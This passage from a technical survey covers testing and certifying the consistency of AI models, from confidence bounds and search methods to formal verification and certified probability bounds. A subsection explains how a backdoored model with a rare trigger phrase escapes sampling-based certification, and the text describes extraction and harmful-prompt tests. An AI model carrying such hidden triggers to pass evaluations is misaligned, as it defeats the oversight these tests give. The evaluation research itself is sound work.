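| Check used for the repair | Failures on that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
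| ExpEvidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The repair worked on the checks it used but didn't reliably carry over to the others. After the negation repair, failures on the And check rose from 20% to 65%. Accuracy improved in two cases and worsened in two, and the researchers conclude there was no reliable gain. ExpEvidence looks the most promising because it lowered the average violation on all ten checks. But the share of negation checks that failed rose from 43% to 53%, and without error margins, the small improvement in accuracy could be due to chance.

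This is compatible with the theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error in every possible world. Dragonevskiy extends this to checks on small groups. For M, moving 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the summed squared error by 0.02 whether or not M damages the liver. But the guarantee covers only the pair's total error. If M does damage the liver, the forecast for that statement gets worse, falling from 0.7 to 0.6. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one forecast from each set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be more accurate.

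In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news articles, rewarding accuracy and well-judged confidence. They report that the model also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' long-range questions about events up to 2028, although the training never rewarded consistency. Learning to forecast therefore seems to make a model somewhat more consistent, while the evidence that imposing consistency improves forecasts is much weaker.

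Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text can itself cause incoherence. If authors who believe a claim write 80% of the formal texts about it, and authors who deny it write 80% of the informal ones, a model that predicts text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. Both probabilities are good predictions of the text, but together they are incoherent as beliefs about the claim.

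To fix this, he trains the model against a trader that looks for Dutch books. In small models this cut the trader's guaranteed profit on negation about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers until he added a term that rewarded calibration. A 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly coherent but was almost completely confident on most questions, which he counts as a failure. The training did not reduce factual errors.

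### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date from late 2025. Each model saw 60 days of returns and gave probabilities for 14 events on the next day, each in a separate session. Mean incoherence ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores were much closer, between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. The test covers only one narrow kind of forecast, so it supports the link between coherence and accuracy but does not show that the link holds elsewhere.

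Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks also increased incoherence, some of them about tenfold. The worst was a user's note that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Randomness explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repeats.

Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single query reduced the incoherence almost to zero. The model can evidently make its probabilities consistent when they are all in the same context. Users who ask the questions in separate conversations don't get that benefit.

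## Testing consistency by sampling and by search

The failure rates reported so far all come from finite sets of questions. When a model answers such a set without contradicting itself, the limit this puts on its contradiction rate depends on how many questions there were and how the examiner chose them.

### What 3,000 passes show

Suppose an examiner picks 3,000 medicines at random from a very long list, asks the model about "M can damage the liver" and its negation for each, and finds no contradiction. If the model contradicts itself on a share p of the list, the chance that 3,000 independent draws all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and smaller for any larger p. So either the true rate is below 0.1%, or the examiner has seen a result that would come up at most one time in twenty. This is what a 95% confidence bound means. The same calculation for n pairs gives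 the "rule of three":

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A service that answers a million such pairs a day could contradict itself 1,000 times a day and still be within a bound of 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require sampling three million pairs, or six million conversations.

A large number of answers can also make a test look stronger than it is. Asking 30 pairs a hundred times each gives 3,000 results too, but if the model either always or never contradicts itself on a given pair, the repeats add nothing, and the bound for the whole list is about 10%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a study of how to compare language models, therefore separates estimates for a single prompt, for a fixed set of prompts and for the population that the prompts come from. It also notes that having 95% confidence in each of several intervals doesn't give 95% confidence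 that all of them hold. An examiner who runs ten consistency checks can correct for this by computing each bound at 99.5% confidence, which raises the bound for 3,000 pairs without a contradiction from 0.1% to 0.18%.

### The exact interval

When some pairs fail, the examiner can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For x failures in n independent draws, its lower end p_L is the failure rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end p_U is the rate at which x or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%:

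$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

Three contradictions in 3,000 pairs give an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. With no contradictions, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.12% for 3,000 pairs. This is slightly looser than the rule of three because half of the interval's 5% error is for the lower end. The interval is called exact because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, shrinks to a single point at zero when the sample has no contradictions.

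The interval gives little information about how common very rare failures are. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's replies to one fixed prompt and checked for harmful ones. At temperature 0.7 they found none, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they found four, and the interval jumped with each one. They then searched for harmful replies and added up the model's probabilities for those they found, which gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on luck in sampling.

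### Certificates for a chosen distribution

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe Lumos, a programming language for producing such certificates. A Lumos program specifies how to draw a random prompt, sends it to the model and passes the reply to a judge, which can be a text-matching rule or another model. The judge returns 1 if the reply meets the requirement and 0 if not. Lumos repeats this n times and computes the Clopper–Pearson interval. In one medical example, the program picks a random drug from a database of over 100,000 entries, then a disease that the drug treats and another that makes it dangerous, and turns these into a multiple-choice question about which drug fits both facts.

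A program can also apply self-composition by calling the model twice per run and returning one result for the pair. Chaudhary and colleagues do this to test for bias. Each run draws a random series of provocative instructions and adds it to the start of two prompts that differ only in whether an engineer is male or female. A classifier decides whether the two replies are alike, and the interval comes from 1,000 runs. To certify negation consistency, an examiner could write a program that draws a medicine and an organ, asks the model for the two verdicts in separate conversations and records whether they are opposite.

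The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and all follow the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that a judge model get a new session for every run and that tools neither reuse stored answers nor change during the test. The judge's mistakes also affect the certificate. If a judge catches only 80% of contradictions, 3,000 pairs with no detected contradiction give an upper bound of 0.125% on the true rate, not 0.1%.

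Their tests of models that answer questions about driving scenes show how much the result depends on the distribution. They asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible, in scenes where it always was. With 200 samples in each condition, the 95% interval for its accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. On another question, whether the car needed to stop, rain raised the interval from 49–61% to 79–90%, and a certificate for clear weather would not have predicted either change.

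The distribution of replies also depends on the decoding settings. Chaudhary and colleagues used prompts designed to extract private email addresses from two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. With one reply per prompt at default settings, the interval for the share of replies that kept the address private was 94% to 99% for both models. A tool that considers all possible replies and bounds the probability that the address stays private gave average bounds of 39% to 90% for Llama and 52% to 76% for Qwen.

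A change to the model or its instructions can also invalidate a certificate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rates of models that screen other models' output. The guarantee assumes that the screened model's weights, decoding method, system prompt and prompt distribution stay fixed. If a change to any of these alters the distribution, the certificate must be recomputed.

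### Random and directed search in chess

Instead of estimating how often a model fails, an examiner can look for failures deliberately. Fluri and colleagues compared the two approaches on Leela Chess Zero. Besides the rotations and mirror images described earlier, they used three checks on middle-game positions from master-level games:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
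- **Recommended move:** the value should barely change when the engine plays the move it rates best.
- **Position mirroring:** giving White's setup to Black and Black's to White doesn't change who is better off.

The table shows how often the engine's two evaluations differed by more than each amount, on its scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
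| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

The large discrepancies are rare but serious. In one master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

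No mirrored position produced a difference above 0.75. If the positions were a random sample of such middle games, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 130,000 on the rate of these errors. Failures also become rarer as the engine gets stronger. When Fluri and colleagues let it examine eight times as many continuations per position, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Finding failures in a stronger engine by random sampling therefore takes more positions and more computation per position.

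Their alternative was a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection and random change. It needs only the engine's evaluations, not its internal numbers:

1. The program creates 1,000 random positions without pawns and scores each by how much the engine's evaluation changes when the board turns 180 degrees.
2. It selects positions with high scores and pairs them up.
3. It swaps some pieces between the two boards in a pair, then makes a small random change to each board, such as moving one piece.
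4. After up to 20 rounds it starts again with new random positions, until it has examined 50,000 in total.

The table compares this with 50,000 random positions, using a stronger setting of the engine than in the previous table.

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
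| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, which matches the first run for differences above 0.75. The gain was larger in the second run, but the exact multiple is uncertain because 0.01% of 50,000 random positions is only about five failures. The algorithm found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did, so it is useful mainly for finding severe errors.

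Each position that the search finds is a real counterexample, but the search's percentages don't estimate a failure rate. The positions in one round descend from those in the previous round, so they are not independent, and they don't occur in those proportions in real games. A Clopper–Pearson interval computed from them would not be a valid confidence interval for the failure rate.

Access to a model's internals can make the search more targeted. Fluri and colleagues trained an older language model for legal text to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation, and tested it on 500 cases. Rewording a random fact changed the prediction only when it was already borderline. When they reworded the fact that received the most attention from the model, half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions flipped.

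### Metamorphic and property testing

Software engineers have long checked relations between outputs to test programs whose correct output they don't know. For instance, they can test a program that computes sines by checking that it gives the same result for x and π − x. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998, and Fluri and colleagues describe their own checks as a case of it. The relation need not be equality. In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and Fluri and colleagues then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

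Metamorphic testing finds errors, but a long run of passes gives no guarantee about the program as a whole. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, provides such guarantees for some relations. Its best-known example is the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990). A function f is linear if f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z) for all x and z, and the test checks this equation for x and z picked at random. *Oracle-Checker Scheme for Evaluating a Generative Large Language Model* (Zeng, Wang and Ibbetson, 2024) states the guarantee for functions that differ from every linear function on more than a share ε of inputs. Each check fails with probability at least 3ε − 6ε² if ε is at most 1/4, and at least 2/9 if f is further away than that.

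So if f passes 101 tests in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence that some linear function agrees with f on at least 99% of inputs. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

This result applies directly to coherence for one family of questions. Each question has the form "Is an odd number of these statements true?", where the statements are any selection from a fixed list of basic statements. The sum of two selections contains the statements that appear in exactly one of them. In any possible world, the correct answers for two selections and their sum include an even number of yeses. Conversely, if a model's answers always have this pattern, they are all correct in the world where each statement is true exactly when the model says yes to it alone. A model is therefore coherent on these questions exactly when its answers form a linear function, and 101 passes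 show that one possible world fits at least 99% of its answers.

The model that repeats the majority view of three doctors shows why the test uses three questions. It asserts that M can damage the liver and that M can damage the kidneys. It also answers yes to "an odd number of these is true", because two of the doctors each think M damages only one of these organs. As before, no test on pairs can catch this model. With two basic statements there are four possible selections, including the empty one, and the linearity test catches the model in 6 of the 16 ways to draw two of them.

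### What the guarantee assumes

The step from random local checks to a nearly coherent model relies on several assumptions that ordinary questions don't satisfy.

The examiner must draw uniformly from all selections of basic statements. With 300 basic statements, a typical selection contains about 150, and nobody asks questions about that many at once. Only 300 of the 2³⁰⁰ possible questions are about a single statement, so the model could get all 300 wrong and still be 99% coherent by this measure.

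The model must also have one fixed answer to each question, which can't depend on chance or on the other questions in the test. The examiner therefore needs a fresh conversation for each question and a way to handle random sampling. A refusal has to count as a failure, since the theorem covers only functions that have a value for every input.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for relations with a suitable theorem. Negation consistency is an easy case. If each statement belongs to exactly one pair with its negation, reversing one answer in every failing pair repairs the model without affecting any other pair. A model that fails on 0.1% of pairs can therefore be made consistent on negation by changing 0.05% of its answers. When questions belong to several checks, repairing one check can break another. For example, when Paleka and colleagues repaired forecasts for negation, failures on the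 And check rose. The linearity theorem overcomes this problem for its own family of questions, but it does not cover an arbitrary mix of questions connected by "and", "or" and implication.

### The oracle-checker scheme

Zeng and colleagues tried to apply these ideas to language models. They treat the model as an oracle whose answers may be wrong, and write a simpler program, called a checker, that accepts or rejects an answer after querying the model on related questions.

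In one experiment, GPT-3.5 listed the entities, such as people and places, in each sentence. The checker replaced random subsets of these entities with synonyms and used a version of the linearity test to check whether the model still picked out the same entities. A model passes if its decision about one entity doesn't depend on changes to the others. The checker accepted the model's lists for 79.5% of 5,000 sentences from a general dataset but only 48.4% of 500 sentences from a processor manual.

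These acceptance rates come from a lenient test. Each sentence got five tests, which even if run strictly would catch a function that is 5% away from linear only about half the time. The checker also ran every request 11 times and passed a test if any of the 1,331 combinations of results satisfied the rule. In accepted sentences, only about 38% of the combinations did. The theorem assumes a single fixed output per input, so its guarantee doesn't apply when any one of many combinations is enough to pass.

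Another experiment concerned pairs of sentences that GPT-3.5 had judged different in meaning. It was based on a test for whether two networks of linked points are different. If someone claims that they are, the checker secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks them which network it came from. If the networks are the same apart from their labels, they can only guess, and would get 20 such questions right about once in a million attempts, even if they were trying to deceive the checker.

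Language has no exact equivalent of shuffling labels, so Zeng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases of both sentences in each pair. The checker looked for a paraphrase of one sentence that it could also match to the other, and found one for 858 of 1,832 pairs. In about 62% of these, GPT-3.5 called the paraphrase equivalent to both sentences, contradicting its verdict that the two sentences were not equivalent. For the 942 pairs where the checker could match neither the sentences nor a paraphrase, it used a random paraphrase and found a contradiction in 18%. The sentences in the 858 pairs were probably closer in meaning, which may explain part of the difference. Both rates are higher than the 11.8% of pairs on which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the researchers asked the same question five times, although that test used a different sample.

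### Why a rare trigger escapes

Suppose someone trains a model to answer consistently unless the prompt contains a particular five-word phrase, in which case it says yes to everything. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in a billion, a test with 3,000 random pairs, or 6,000 prompts, has about a 6 in a million chance of including it. The examiner would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once.

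The certificate from the 3,000 pairs would still be correct, because the model's failure rate on that distribution is below 0.1%. But the certificate only bounds an average, so it doesn't protect against someone who knows the phrase and puts it in every prompt, which raises the failure rate to 100%.

A directed search may not help either. The genetic algorithm worked in chess because a position with a discrepancy of 0.3 is a good starting point for finding one with 0.5. A prompt with four of the five trigger words may get exactly the same answers as a prompt with none, so the search would have no partial success to build on. With 10,000 common words there are 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and trying a million of them per second would take about three million years. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal traces of a trigger, but only a proof that covers every prompt would rule one out.

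A trigger can also be absent from tests but common in use. A model might contradict itself only when the prompt gives a date after the model's release. Tests run before release with the current date in the prompt would miss this, however many questions they used. Sampling real conversations would reveal it, but only after users had started getting contradictory answers.

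## Proving consistency over all inputs

Ruling out a rare trigger requires a proof that covers every input. For small networks, researchers have proved that relations between two outputs hold for all inputs by using self-composition, which places copies of the network side by side.

### Joining two copies into one network

Verifiers are programs that try to prove facts about a neural network. They typically take a box of inputs, in which each number lies between fixed limits, and decide whether the output is at least zero for every input in the box. A consistency rule compares several outputs, so it doesn't have this form. Boetius and Leue convert it by adding two small networks to the copies of the network under test, one to generate the related inputs and one to test the outputs.

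Suppose a small network f takes a list x of numbers describing a medicine, plus a switch. With the switch at 1, it gives the probability that the medicine can damage the liver, and with the switch at 0, the probability that it cannot. To prove that the two always sum to within 0.05 of 1:

1. The generator takes x and returns two inputs, (x, 1) and (x, 0).
2. Each input passes through its own copy of f.
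3. The output test subtracts the error in the sum from 0.05.

The combined network is

$$g(x) = 0.05 - |f(x,1) + f(x,0) - 1|$$

The rule holds for every medicine in the box exactly when g(x) ≥ 0 throughout the box, a condition that a verifier can take as input. Boetius and Leue prove this equivalence for any number of copies. The proof is short because g encodes the rule directly.

The two added networks must be exact, so people construct them by hand instead of training them. They can be built from weighted sums and ReLU units, as many networks are. A ReLU unit returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the absolute value |a| is ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), and the larger of a and b is ReLU(a − b) + b. A generator can use such formulas to enforce an order between inputs. For the rule that a higher dose never lowers the predicted risk, it takes any two inputs and puts the smaller dose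 in the first and the larger in the second.

The And check from the table of forecasting rules fits the same scheme with three copies because it uses only sums, minimums and maximums. The Cond check needs a verifier that also handles products, because it multiplies two probabilities, which weighted sums and ReLU units can't do exactly.

Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, write the doubled network as a single ordinary one. If a layer of the original has weights W and constants b, the doubled layer has

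$$W' = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b' = \begin{bmatrix} b \\ b \end{bmatrix}$$

The zeros keep the copies from affecting each other until the output test compares them.

### What the verifier does

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once the case is fixed for every unit, the whole network is a single linear function and the proof is easy. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 10¹⁵ for a network with 50 units and 10³⁰ for its doubled version. Khedr and Shoukry note that finding a counterexample is NP-hard in general.

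The verifier, PeregriNN, starts with an approximation. If the input to a unit lies between −1 and 3, the true output follows a line that bends at zero. The verifier allows any output inside the triangle that has this bent line as two of its sides. At an input of 0, for example, the triangle includes outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. If no point in the approximation breaks the rule, no real input does either, and the rule is proved. Otherwise the verifier refines the approximation, for instance by treating positive and negative inputs to a unit separately, until it finds a proof or a real counterexample.

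Doubling the network adds another difficulty, because bounding each copy separately can give a loose bound on their sum. Suppose f gives 0.3 + 0.6x for the statement and 0.7 − 0.6x for its negation, where x is a single number between 0 and 1. The sum is always 1. But a verifier that bounds each copy separately gets ranges of 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7, which only place the sum between 0.4 and 1.6. Cutting the range of x into ten pieces narrows this to between 0.94 and 1.06. A verifier that keeps its bounds as expressions in x can cancel the two terms and get exactly 1. So the proof depends on using the fact that both copies receive the same x. Boetius and Leue say their general method doesn't remove the need for specialised techniques that encode the two copies together.

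Their paper contains no experiments, but they report that in 2017 researchers found global robustness infeasible to prove with the verifiers of the time, and that later work succeeded. One possible reason for the later success is that trained networks seem to use far fewer combinations of unit behaviour than they could.

### What researchers have proved

The largest networks in the two studies below have about 50 or 60 units. They are classifiers that make decisions about people from tables of data, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. The relation is fairness or robustness. Like paraphrase invariance, it requires two inputs to get the same answer if they differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.

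Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, begin from the chain problem, which makes a network constant if all nearby inputs must get the same class. They apply the rule only where the network is confident:

$$\forall x, x':\; \text{close}(x,x') \wedge \text{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(x'))$$

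Here conf is the probability of the most likely class and κ is a threshold. The answer may change from yes to no along a chain of inputs, but only where the network's confidence is at most κ.

Confidence comes from a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The proof uses Marabou, a verifier that accepts only functions made of straight pieces, so 35 straight segments replace the softmax curve. The resulting error has a proven bound, which is 0.01 with two classes. Proving the rule for the approximate network at confidence above 0.74 therefore proves it for the original network above 0.75.

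They trained four networks of up to 50 units and ran the proofs on one processor. For the credit network, they found counterexamples to robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. The other three networks were robust above 0.5, and each proof took less than a minute. Robustness may have been easy to achieve for these three. The income network, which predicted whether people earn more than $50,000, was 77% accurate, but about three-quarters of the people in its dataset earn less than that, so a network that almost ignored its inputs would score nearly as well.

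The fairness rule compares people who differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise alike:

| Network | Attribute | Confidence above | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| Credit risk | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| Reoffending | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
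| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

The network that predicts reoffending can be over 99% confident about one person and still give the opposite prediction for someone who differs only in ethnicity. The last proof took about 400 times as long as finding the counterexample above it. One violating pair is enough to disprove consistency, while a proof has to rule out every such pair.

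Khedr and Shoukry also trained networks to satisfy such a rule. Their networks had two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 for the credit data, and training penalized the largest difference that the doubled network allowed between similar people. They then divided the possible inputs into parts, one for each combination of categories such as occupation and marital status, and counted the parts where the verifier proved the network fair. In the table, similar people may differ in the sensitive attribute and slightly in numbers such as age.

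| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Parts proved, ordinary training | Parts proved, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84.6% | 82.3% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Credit risk | 75.3% | 73.0% | 8.6% | 95.1% |
| Reoffending | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law students | 87.6% | 79.9% | 6.9% | 51.9% |

These percentages don't measure how many people the network treats unfairly, because a single counterexample disqualifies a whole part and some parts may describe almost nobody. The penalty also lowered accuracy. When Khedr and Shoukry raised it far enough to prove the network fair on every part of the credit data, accuracy fell to 66%, below the roughly 70% that a network would get by calling everyone a good risk.

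They also tested the usual approach of proving fairness only near known data points. In one setting, the income network passed this local proof at 100% of the known points, but only 66% of the parts passed the proof over all inputs. The remaining counterexamples were far from the training data, so tests based on that data would miss them.

### A finite problem that is too large

Networks of this size probably have a few thousand parameters, while the smallest language model in the proofs described below has 3 billion. Its inputs also differ, because text consists of discrete tokens. A verifier can put a box around the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the box also contains vectors that no text produces, and a counterexample at one of those would not correspond to any prompt.

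The softmax step doesn't carry over either. The error bound that Athavale and colleagues prove grows with the number of classes. It is about 0.5 for ten classes and almost 1 for a modern model's roughly 150,000 tokens, which is too loose to be useful for bounding any token's probability. An examiner can avoid this problem by comparing a single yes token with a single no token, which leaves only two classes but ignores every other reply.

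In principle, a simpler method works for any language model. Suppose prompts and answers have a maximum length, decoding is greedy (the software always picks the most likely token), and a program can decide which prompts are related. The hardware and batch size must also be fixed, because they can change even greedy output. Then there are finitely many prompts, each with one answer, so a computer can run them all and compare the results. Consistency is therefore decidable, meaning that some program always finishes with the right answer.

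Running a model on every prompt is impractical in general because there are too many prompts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the figure given in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), there are 150,000ⁿ possible prompts of n tokens. For six tokens, about the length of "M can damage the liver", that is about 10³¹ prompts. Running them all at a billion per second would take about 360 trillion years, or 26,000 times the age of the universe. For 1,000 tokens, which is a few pages, there are about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ prompts.

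Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and leaving them out requires a rule for what counts as a sensible question. The simplest rule is a template. With 100,000 medicines and 50 organs, "[medicine] can damage the [organ]" gives 5 million statements. Putting "It is not the case that" in front of each gives their negations, for 10 million prompts in all. At a thousand prompts per second, a computer could run these in under three hours. If no pair fails, the examiner has proved consistency for every input in the set without analyzing the network mathematically. The proof does not cover questions phrased in any other way.

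### Bounds for one prompt

When software draws tokens at random, each prompt has many possible answers, so even a claim about one prompt needs a proof. Wadhwa and colleagues' system, BEAVER, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's answer has a given property. The bounds are sound, meaning that the true probability always lies between them, whereas a confidence interval can miss it because of unlucky sampling.

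The property can be anything that a deterministic program, which they call an oracle, can decide by reading a finished answer. Suppose the oracle decides whether the answer amounts to a yes, and the model has to judge whether M can damage the liver. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers and always works next on the most probable unfinished branch. In this invented example, all tokens not shown have probability zero:

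| Step | Answer so far | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | 1.00 | Run the model: "Yes" 0.92, "No" 0.05, "It" 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.92 | Run the model: end 0.75, full stop 0.15, comma 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes (finished) | 0.75 | Oracle: yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes. | 0.15 | Run the model: end 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | Yes. (finished) | 0.15 | Oracle: yes | 0.90 | 1 |
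| 6 | No | 0.05 | Run the model: end 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 7 | No (finished) | 0.05 | Oracle: not yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The third and fourth columns give the probability of the whole answer up to that point, not of the last token alone. The lower bound is the total probability of finished answers that amount to yes. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of finished answers that don't. The 0.05 gap between the bounds is the total probability of the two unfinished branches, "Yes," and "It". Either branch could still lead to a yes or to some other answer, since an answer may begin "Yes, people often claim that, but" and go on to deny the claim.

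An examiner can stop at any step and the bounds will still hold. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of work resolves every branch above a chosen probability ε with fewer runs of the model. The number of runs stays manageable because the probabilities of all answer beginnings of a given length sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. For answers of up to 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000 runs. On one of their tests, four of the models averaged between 450 and 600 runs per prompt.

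### One certified pair

Suppose BEAVER has proved that the model answers yes to "M can damage the liver" with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, and yes to its negation with a probability between 0.02 and 0.04. Adding the lower bounds and adding the upper bounds gives

$$0.92 \;\le\; F(P) + F(\neg P) \;\le\; 0.99$$

The pair therefore meets the negation rule to within 0.08, but not exactly, because the sum is at least 0.01 too low. Some of the shortfall could come from answers that are neither yes nor no.

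The bounds also limit how often a user would see a contradiction. Two fresh conversations draw their answers independently, so the probability of a yes to both questions lies between 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% and 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8%. To prove that a contradiction occurs less than once in a million pairs, an examiner would have to resolve nearly all of the remaining probability, including answers that almost never occur.

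The certificate depends on several conditions:

- It covers one set of model weights and exactly these two prompts.
- It applies to sampling at temperature 1, and not to other temperatures or to software that discards unlikely tokens.
- BEAVER cuts answers off at a maximum length and treats them as finished.
- The examiner needs the probability of every next token, which rules out most models that are available only as a paid service.
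- If the oracle misreads an answer, the bounds are correct for the oracle's reading and wrong for the intended one.

### How tight the bounds are

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using one or two high-end graphics processors. The three tasks used prompts meant to make the models leak email addresses, write insecure code or continue a toxic text, and none tested consistency. Each task had 300 prompts, and answers could have at most 16 tokens on the first task and 32 on the others. The researchers called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of giving a bad answer.

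On the toxicity task with Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. A method that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones also gives sound bounds, but it proved only 34 prompts risky and left 266 undecided, with more than four times as many runs of the model. Repeated samples take as much computation as new ones but don't tighten the bounds. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks.

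The bounds were still wide. On toxic text, the gap between the average lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.22 to 0.39, depending on the model. The gaps add up for a pair of prompts, so the sum of two such probabilities would be uncertain by 0.4 or more, which is too loose to certify much about negation. One-word verdicts should give tighter bounds, because a few answers hold most of the probability, but the experiments didn't include any.

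The problem is worse for longer answers. Over hundreds of tokens, the probability spreads across so many texts that none may exceed ε, which leaves every branch unresolved and the bounds close to 0 and 1. This matters for reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues handle these models by sampling a chain, holding it fixed and bounding only the answer that follows. A certificate for a pair would then cover one chain for the statement and one for its negation, and other chains might lead to other verdicts. Checking the chain also cannot replace bounding the answer. On the code task, when the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the final answer still had a proven risk of more than 10% in 22% of cases for one reasoning model and 49% for another.

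Nazeri and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the probability of harmful replies. Their search also explores the tree of possible answers, but it favours branches that look likely to become harmful. To identify those branches, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, average the model's internal activity over each group, and use the difference between the averages as a search direction. This direction is a heuristic, but a bad one can't make the bound unsound, because a poor search only finds fewer harmful replies whose probabilities it can add up.

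The search relies on the assumption that a reply containing something harmful stays harmful however it continues, so it can stop at that point and count the whole branch as harmful. In most of the tests, the oracle was a short list of forbidden phrases. The models were Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. For one dangerous request to the smallest model, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the proven lower bound on the probability of a forbidden phrase was 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1.0. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful reply, which showed only that the probability was probably below about 4% at the lower temperature and 5% at the higher one.

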